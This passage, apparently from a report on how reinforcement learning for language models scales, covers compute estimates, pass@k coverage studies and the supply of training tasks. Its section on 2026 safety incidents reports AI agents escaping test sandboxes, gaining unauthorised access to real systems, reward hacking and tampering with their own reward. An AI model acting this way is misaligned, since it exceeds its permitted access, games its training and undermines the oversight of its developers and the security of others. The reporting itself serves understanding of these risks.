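The limit on each update can make the problem worse. If a token's new probability can't go far beyond 1.2 times its old one, one batch can raise it from 80 to 96 per cent, but only from 1 to 1.2 per cent. Rare choices therefore need many more successful batches to become common. DAPO allows larger proportional increases than decreases, partly to give rare tokens more room to grow. When Khatri and colleagues tested different limits on increases, the performance ceiling rose with the limit up to a point and then fell. This supports a link between exploration and the ceiling, although changing the limit affects more than entropy.

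More randomness doesn't always help. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that the higher limit prevents entropy from collapsing but that performance still stalls later. Too much entropy is also harmful, because random variation between attempts hides the effect of good choices. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that rewarding the model for higher entropy, while penalizing it for moving far from the original model, helped on easier problems but made training unstable on hard ones. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues found in a preliminary search on video games that the best strength for such an entropy reward stayed the same across compute budgets.

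Khatri and colleagues also found evidence against using entropy to predict the ceiling. Entropy fell at nearly the same rate per training step in their runs with batches of 768 and 2,048, yet the larger batch reached a ceiling 3.5 percentage points higher and did much better on separate contest problems. The two models were about equally predictable at each step, so the larger batch's advantage must have come from something else, such as less noisy updates.

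## How much have AI developers scaled reinforcement learning, and what did it buy?

The companies that train the leading language models rarely say how much compute they use for RL. They have released some totals, some ratios between one model and the next, and a few charts, which are enough for a rough estimate of how much the extra compute improved the models. Toby Ord's estimate, which has drawn the most attention, implies that RL was an efficient use of compute only while it made up a small part of the total used for training.

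### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has given some of the most detailed figures. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75 per cent of the compute DeepSeek used for pre-training. Training R1, the model that followed, took about 80 hours on the same chips, so the two runs together used little more than 5 per cent of the pre-training compute.

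Outside estimates had been much higher. Before DeepSeek released its GPU-hours, *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used a figure of about 20 per cent for R1. That figure was based on the assumption that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. But R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, which at 10,000 tokens each comes to only 53 billion tokens. Estimates for companies that disclose less could be just as far off.

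OpenAI released o3 four months after its predecessor, o1, and said that o3 had used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI argues that this almost certainly refers to the RL stage alone. OpenAI's chart includes an early version of o1 that used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute but solved about 25 per cent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics contest. A model could hardly have done that if so little compute had covered all its training, including pre-training.

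Elon Musk's xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 also included a chart suggesting that RL had used about as much compute as pre-training.

| Model | RL compute | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% of pre-training |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% of pre-training |
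| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 101,000 H800 GPU-hours | 3.75% of pre-training |
| o3 (OpenAI) | no total given | about 10 times o1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | no total given | about 10 times Grok 3, and roughly equal to pre-training |

The first two rows are poor guides to how much RL a leading model needs. Microsoft and Nvidia had first trained the models in those rows to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, so they already had much of the skill when RL began. Nvidia's model reached scores comparable to those of R1 and o1.

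### Why growth from a small base has to slow

When RL uses only a tiny share of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and barely change the total. This is no longer true once RL uses as much compute as pre-training.

Suppose pre-training always takes 1,000 units of compute, while RL starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold at each step. The last column of the table shows how long the developer would wait for each step if its total training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the largest training runs.

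| RL compute | Total compute | Increase in the total | Wait at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | – | – |
| 10 | 1,010 | 1.01× | 2 days |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1.09× | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.8× | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 5.5× | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 9.2× | 19 months |

The early steps in scaling reinforcement learning take so little compute that their pace depends on engineering. OpenAI took four months to get from o1 to o3. For the later steps, developers have to wait for more hardware, and a tenfold increase takes up to 20 months.

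Epoch AI used this argument to predict a slowdown. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would catch up with the largest training budgets, perhaps within a year, and then grow only as fast as those budgets. Even if each tenfold increase still improved performance by the same amount, the yearly gain from adding RL compute would then fall to about a fifth of what it was between o1 and o3.

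In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. He called this a "unique 'crossover point'", which suggests that he didn't expect gains to stay so cheap either.

Slower growth in compute may not slow the models' improvement by as much. Epoch AI acknowledges that most of the progress may have come from better data and algorithms, which depend less directly on compute growth. But developers also have to run many experiments to find out which problems and rewards work, and these could take compute that would otherwise go into the main training run.

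### How Ord compared training with thinking time

The small-base argument covers how quickly RL compute can grow, but not how much each increase improves a model. Ord measured that improvement by comparing RL with test-time compute, counted in reasoning tokens.

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute, and each covers a hundredfold range of compute. OpenAI first published them without numbers on the compute axes, but a later version with labels confirmed the range. Ord reproduces the labeled charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 paper version of his essay.

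A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half the gain. Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. A rise of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points for each, so a rise of 60 points would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of 4,300. Ord checked his estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, on which the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold range. That slope gives a factor of 7,400. Either way, the factor is in the thousands, compared with a hundred for test-time compute.

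Ord also compared how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed roughly a third as many tokens. This fits the rule, because half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.2. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software benchmark and a science benchmark. Ord says this would fit if GPT-5 had used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but he inferred that amount from the expected pattern, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm the rule.

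### From one benchmark to a whole generation of models

Ord then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. He used Jones's work on Hex and an estimate by Epoch AI to equate 100 times the training compute with about 1,000 times the test-time compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute for the same gain, six instead of three, he concluded that RL compute would have to grow by a factor of a million.

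This step is much weaker than the first. Jones found that ten times the training cut the search needed in Hex 15-fold, which implies only a 225-fold cut for 100 times the training. Using 225 instead of 1,000 lowers Ord's final estimate from a million to about 50,000. It's also unclear whether a ratio from a board game, or from models that had not yet learned to reason at length, applies to reasoning models.

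Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, so using a million times as much compute in the same time would take 200 billion of them. A 50,000-fold increase would be hardly more affordable, because it would still take 10 billion.

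Ord forecast that a further tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL. After that, he expected most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use of the model instead of being a one-time training cost.

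### Hex had a far better exchange rate

Ord estimates that training a language model with ten times as much RL compute replaces only about a factor of three in test-time compute. In Hex, ten times as much training compute replaces a factor of 15. Cutting test-time compute by a factor of 225 would therefore take 100 times as much training in Hex, but about 50,000 times as much RL for a language model.

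The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models because Jones counted all of a Hex network's training, while Ord counts only the last stage of a language model's. When RL compute goes from 1 to 10 per cent of pre-training compute, total training compute rises by only 9 per cent, yet the model needs a third as many tokens. In Hex, 9 per cent more training would have saved about 10 per cent of the search.

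By these figures, while RL used little compute relative to pre-training, scaling it up helped language models much more than the same proportional increase in total training compute helped in Hex. The advantage disappears when RL starts from about a fifth of pre-training compute. A tenfold increase in RL from there raises total training compute about 2.5 times, which in Hex would also have cut the search needed to a third. When RL starts from a larger share, the language model gains less than it would in Hex.

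This also explains why developers could be enthusiastic about the same evidence that made Ord pessimistic. A company pays for training once, but pays for tokens every time someone uses the model. Saving two thirds of the tokens with 9 per cent more training is an excellent investment, but it is very little evidence of what the next increase in training would achieve.

### Objections to the estimate

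Ord's central figure comes from one company's charts for one mathematics contest, and the straight lines on them may be the middle of an S-curve. He argues that other companies can't have found a much better rate, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. But they could have reached that level with different amounts of compute, and they publish too little for anyone to check. If individual runs also level off the way Khatri and colleagues found, a large gain from a fixed setup could take more compute than Ord estimates, or be out of reach.

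OpenAI may also have changed the base model, the training problems or the algorithm between o1, o3 and GPT-5, and any of these changes could reduce the number of tokens a model needs. The curves within a single training run don't have this problem, so they are better evidence than the comparisons between finished models.

Critics have also objected that Ord's exchange rate doesn't account for RL's purpose of raising the highest score a model can reach. If a model without RL levels off at 40 per cent however long it reasons, and RL lets it reach 70 per cent, then no amount of test-time compute is equivalent to the RL. Ord does note that some models level off below 80 per cent on some benchmarks.

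Ord also agrees that RL makes long reasoning useful. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which it was probably built from. When their outputs were the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long. Ord counts that gain under test-time compute, because users pay for it every time they use the model. His critics would credit it to RL, because Sonnet 3.6 could not have used the extra tokens well. The gain needs both RL and longer reasoning, and the two sides disagree more about how to divide the credit than about the evidence.

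The disagreement matters for the next round of training. If each increase in RL lets models reason usefully for longer, developers may keep benefiting from scaling it for some time, as long as users think the answers are worth the higher price. People will probably pay much more for a week's worth of programming work than for a better answer to an everyday question.

Better methods could change how much improvement a given amount of compute brings. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute. Khatri and colleagues found that changes in the training recipe could raise the performance ceiling or let a model reach it with less compute. A slope that OpenAI measured in 2024 therefore may not hold for the methods of 2026. But such gains would come from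 researchers' work on methods, so they don't support the claim that compute by itself keeps improving models.

The slope may be shallow partly because attempts often get longer during RL. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. Even if each tenfold increase in steps brought the same gain, the line would be half as steep plotted against compute as against steps. Developers could avoid some of this by limiting the length of attempts, though hard problems may need long ones.

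### The record since October 2025

Models have kept improving at about the same pace since Ord's forecast. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167 on Epoch AI's page about that model, a rise of about 16 points a year.

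Ord's forecast allowed for one or two more tenfold increases in RL compute before AI progress slowed, and a year of normal growth could have supplied the compute for the first. If a company used 1 unit of compute for pre-training and 0.5 for RL in October 2025, its total was 1.5. A fourfold increase takes the total to 6, and if pre-training stays at 1, RL can grow tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. The main test of the forecast comes after that, when RL makes up most of the total and each further tenfold increase needs nearly ten times as much hardware.

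Readers also can't tell from the index where the gains came from. Between GPT-5 and Astra, developers could draw on new base models, better methods and longer reasoning as well as more RL. AI systems have begun to speed up the research too. A METR study published in November 2026 found that AI assistance had almost doubled the rate at which Anthropic improves its models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

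To isolate the effect of RL compute, researchers would need versions of one model that differ only in the amount of RL, all tested with the same number of tokens. Public data on the leading models of 2026 don't allow that comparison. The steady index is therefore equally weak evidence that RL continued to improve models and that, as Ord argues, longer reasoning produced most of the gains.

### When safety incidents stopped the training

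In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some RL training for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns or a shortage of chips. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned RL run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

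Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor before they could resume.

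Fortune (2026) reported that both companies pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic had been struggling with its environments since early in the year. In February, it discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code, and it earned a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

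By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and put them back only after repairs.

To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its closed environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic doesn't consider cheating in training the only cause of its incidents, but the experiment gives developers a reason to check tasks before using RL compute on them.

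OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, this time of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that RL training resumed on 1 October. The models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

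The pauses were short compared with how fast compute grows. OpenAI's two announced stops add up to about 25 days. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 25-day delay leaves a company with about 9 per cent less on any given date than it had planned. The full setback was larger, because some of OpenAI's work stayed on hold until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. Monitoring also requires extra compute on an ongoing basis, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors.

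In November, neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. But employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones.

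On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted more time to improve its safeguards and that no incident had caused the delay. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It can still run RL on its existing models, but it can't start RL on the next base model until that model has been pre-trained.

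## Does reinforcement learning give a language model new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable?

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so human knowledge of Go did not limit it, whereas RL on a language model starts from a base model trained on human text. If RL can only make the base model's existing solutions more frequent, more RL compute will bring performance closer to the base model's ceiling but not raise it. Language models would then lack the room for improvement that the argument from Go depends on.

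Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, RL has probably only made existing abilities more reliable, but if it still fails on some of those problems, RL may have taught the model something new.

### How single attempts improve while coverage shrinks

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

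1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves the easy ones in 40 per cent of attempts and the hard ones in 2 per cent. RL raises the success rate on the easy problems to 90 per cent and lowers it on the hard ones to 0.1 per cent.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
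| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 61% |

The trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it between 4 and 16 attempts. The hard problems account for one percentage point of the base model's pass@1 but almost half of its pass@256. Losing rare solutions therefore hardly affects pass@1, the score that developers usually report.

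### Where the base model overtook the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions that other teams had trained with RL. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on coding and on problems with images gave similar results.

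The trained models also solved few problems that the base models missed. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 problems and tested it on another 821.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
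|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the held-out problems, the last 300 training steps made the trade-off worse, raising pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowering pass@256 by 4.4 points.

The decline was small, however, and did not occur in every comparison. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and one, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on both sets of problems. The 450-step run was also short. It used 128 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, or about 461,000 attempts in total, less than a tenth of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

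They suggest that RL stays close to the base model because the number of possible texts is so large. Text that pre-training made very unlikely is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar solutions. AlphaGo Zero could get around this problem by using search, but standard RL on language models reinforces only what the model itself writes.

### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

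A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99 per cent of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rare correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level word problems that the model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. They also removed the AIME questions that a model could guess without reasoning. On the hardest of the remaining questions, the base model had a valid solution to five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model had one to four of six. The coding results showed the same pattern, and a guessed program is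 very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole finding, though they checked only a handful of contest problems.

Token limits can distort the comparison in favour of the trained model, because base models often write longer answers and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) compared DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its base model on 1,000 problems. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model left 31 per cent of its answers unfinished, compared with 12 per cent for DeepScaleR, and it never overtook DeepScaleR in up to 64 attempts per problem. The base model did overtake DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens, though by a margin that could have been noise, and at 32,000 tokens its lead was clear.

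Most published cases of base models catching up also rest on weak statistical evidence. Chen Yang retested nine trained models at the usual token limits, looking for both a clear early lead over the base model and a clear later deficit. Only one model met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as main evidence. The data behind many of the published curves were therefore too limited to prove that base models catch up, though they may still do so.

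### Does longer training widen the range?

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues claim that prolonged RL lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of models that write formal program specifications, they reported that RL most expanded the range of problems a model could solve where the starting model was weak. If a base model already solves 98 per cent of a benchmark's problems within 256 attempts, training can add few new ones.

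Chen Yang retested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The model beat its base model when given few attempts per problem but fell behind somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained by other teams did not clearly fall behind their base models in up to 128 attempts. The retest provides little evidence about ProRL's claim for tasks where the starting model is weak, because the base model already had some skill at competition mathematics.

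RL had very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. ProRL's base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models Chen Yang studied, RL improved performance on hard problems on average. The trained models fell behind their base models at large k because of the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model had solved and the trained model no longer could. On these, the trained model kept returning to the same wrong answer. It still failed most of them even when Chen Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to start from.

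Chen Yang also trained a small mathematics model with four versions of GRPO and tested each on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts.

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, asked how much of RL's usual gain on a single attempt comes from new problems. The study compared 20 released RL models, including a later version of ProRL's, with the reasoning models they started from. It divided each gain into three parts:

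- finishing, which means giving an answer before the tokens run out;
- reliability, which means being right more often when the model does finish;
- reach, which means success on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

When the starting models had enough tokens to finish their answers, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from more reliable answers to problems they could already solve. Solving problems that had been beyond them added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 per cent of the change came from finishing more answers within the limit, and giving the starting model more tokens recovered most of it. For the later ProRL model, finishing more answers accounted for the whole gain in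 physics at the 8,000-token limit used in its training.

Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model that solves it 8 per cent of the time would fail all eight about half the time. Yang therefore resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After this check, only five (3.5 per cent) still counted as newly solvable.

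The results in *AuXSpec*, by contrast, suggest that RL can add new abilities. The study trained a 27-billion-parameter model, first by imitation and then by RL, to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. On about 300 test problems, the RL model solved 96.3 per cent within 256 attempts and the imitation-trained model solved 85.7 per cent. The RL model solved 33 problems that the imitation-trained model did not, and failed on one that the imitation-trained model solved. The RL model did better with 8 attempts than the imitation-trained model did with 256, so the imitation-trained model would need more than 32 times as many attempts to match it, if it could at all. Specifications are probably much rarer in pre-training text than contest mathematics, which would fit ProRL's claim about weak starting models.

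### Coverage can grow on one task and shrink on another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose fitted compute curves appeared earlier, found both effects in the same models. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same mathematics training as their Qwen model, and sampled 1,024 answers from each model for every test question. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly at least once.

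| Test | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Gemma, before RL | Gemma, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 76.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
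| BoxNet (planning) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, although pass@1 rose in all six. The largest gains in coverage came on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes to their targets. Both models had been weak at it, and neither had trained on it. Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet also rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. Gemma solved more of the puzzles at least once after training, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1 to 7.3 per cent.

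The AIME changes are too small to mean much. Each contest has 30 problems, and Qwen's scores moved because two problems in each year's contest switched between solved and unsolved. Three of those four switches depended on only one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The science scores are also hard to interpret, because GPQA is multiple-choice and a model with 1,024 attempts can guess the right answer to nearly every question at least once.

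Some changes on single problems were too large to be noise. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before training and 749 afterwards. Its original pass rate was almost certainly below 0.3 per cent, so training raised it at least 250-fold. But RL can remove common solutions as well as rare ones. The version of Qwen that also trained on code failed every attempt at a programming problem that the base model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts. All of its programs ran too slowly, while a correct program from the base model used an efficient sorting method.

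### Fewer strategies, and some that looked new

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the solution strategies of the base and trained models on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

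One programming question asks for the places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions. After RL, 11 of 16 answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range.

This doesn't show that RL invented the binary-search solution. A strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 samples. Even on the question with 11 new answers, the base model could use binary search up to about 17 per cent of the time and still plausibly not use it in any of the 16 samples. Comparing a second batch of base-model answers with the first would show how many strategies look new by chance.

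Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain their results with a model of reasoning in two stages. The language model first selects a strategy from a fixed library and then uses it to produce an answer. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and this preference carries over to new problems that resemble them. In the limit of long training with an almost vanishing penalty for departing from the base model, the probability of selecting a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

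(base probability of strategies that training favours and that work here) / (base probability of all strategies that training favours).

Suppose the base model tries strategy A on a new problem with probability 60 per cent, B with 30 and C with 10. If training favours B and C, their probabilities might rise to 75 and 25 per cent, and the model stops using A. It then does better if only C works and always fails if only A works. The same training can therefore widen coverage on one benchmark and narrow it on another. When the model gets a large number of attempts, k, at each problem, its score depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/k, where a small shift in strategy can determine whether it ever succeeds.

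The explanation assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it rules out new ones from the start. It shows that coverage can widen without new strategies, but not that RL created none in practice. It also relies on two assumptions that don't hold in real training: that the training problems have no features in common and, for the result on coverage, that the language model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly.

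### Making unsolvable problems solvable first

RL has nothing to reinforce when a model never solves a problem. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) therefore first train the model to imitate several worked solutions to the problem. They start RL once the model succeeds in at least 5 per cent of attempts. If RL stalls, they increase the number of attempts per problem.

Their clearest demonstration uses a single AIME 2025 problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in all 4,096 attempts. They trained the model on 50 correct solutions written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, which raised its success rate to 1.3 per cent. Because successes were still rare, they used groups of 512 attempts in RL. After 50 steps, the model solved the problem in 80 per cent of attempts.

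The model might have memorized the answer, so Chen and colleagues wrote eight variations with different numbers. It solved some of these before training on them and passed 80 per cent after another 80 steps.

They also applied the full method to a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, using about 4,700 problems in combinatorics and probability. Its score on such problems in the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 24.7 to 40.7 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent after RL without the worked solutions. Its score on a general reasoning test hardly changed.

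In these experiments, the new ability came from the larger model's solutions, and RL made it reliable. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve, where RL had not. This works well for small models, which have stronger ones to learn from. A leading model working on a problem that nobody has solved has no stronger model or known solution to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving without either because its search found better moves than its network chose alone.

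### What would count as a new ability

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines RL as expanding an agent's abilities if the agent solves at least one problem that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition is almost impossible to meet, because a language model gives every token some probability and so would eventually write any correct answer with unlimited attempts.

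By the strict definition, AlphaGo Zero's training added no new ability either, since its untrained network could have played every winning game by chance. But a player choosing at random among 200 legal moves would reproduce a given sequence of 100 moves only about once in 10^230 games. A more useful measure is how many attempts the starting model would need to match the trained one. In the mathematics experiments, tens or hundreds of attempts were often enough, while no practical number would have been enough for AlphaGo Zero's untrained network.

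Greater reliability can also look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would finish about one attempt in 5 billion. At 98 per cent per step, it would finish 13 per cent of attempts. RL that only made each step more reliable would let the model complete a task that its base model would never complete in practice, and those successes could provide rewards for further training. Contest problems with short solutions are a poor test of this effect.

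Mathematical results that are new to humans would show that a system can go beyond the solutions in its training texts, but would not by themselves show that RL was responsible. The base model's existing abilities, longer reasoning or many attempts could each explain them. To test whether RL was responsible, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, the same token limit and at least as many attempts, and check whether it found a valid proof.

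## Will training tasks run out before compute does?

AlphaGo Zero never ran short of practice games, because self-play from an empty board kept producing new ones of the right difficulty. A language model has no single starting point that leads to every other problem, so a person or program has to produce each problem and a way to check the answer. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that text-based models lack a well-defined environment, so researchers use problem sets compiled by people instead.

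### How a fixed set of problems wears out

A model learns from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and as it improves, fewer problems in a fixed set meet that condition. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists and multiply numbers. When they used only the easiest problems, the model mastered them all, the share with mixed results fell to zero, and learning stopped. When they used a much wider range of difficulty, the model did not run out of useful problems, but only a small fraction suited it at any given time, and it learned less from the same compute.

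Even a large collection of problems can stop improving a model. The later ProRL model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic before its scores levelled off. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average on six benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. When Zeng and colleagues trained the levelled-off model on new kinds of problem, it gained 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. The model could still improve, so its scores had levelled off because of the old problems.

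### How often a model can reuse a problem

A model can train on the same problems many times before its performance suffers. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They fixed the total number of training examples and varied how many were different. Repeating a smaller set up to 25 times hardly changed the final error rate. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted, meaning it learned the training problems but did worse on new ones.

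By this result, training on 2,000 problems 25 times each is nearly as useful as training on 50,000 problems once each. Reuse therefore lets a developer increase compute about 25-fold without finding new problems, but only once. If RL compute grows fourfold a year and nothing else changes, it will reach that limit in a little over two years. In practice it should take longer, because larger models, longer attempts and more attempts per problem all use more compute without requiring more problems.

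Tan and colleagues also measured the value of new problems. The share of test problems that a model fails falls as the number of training problems to the power −k, where

k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

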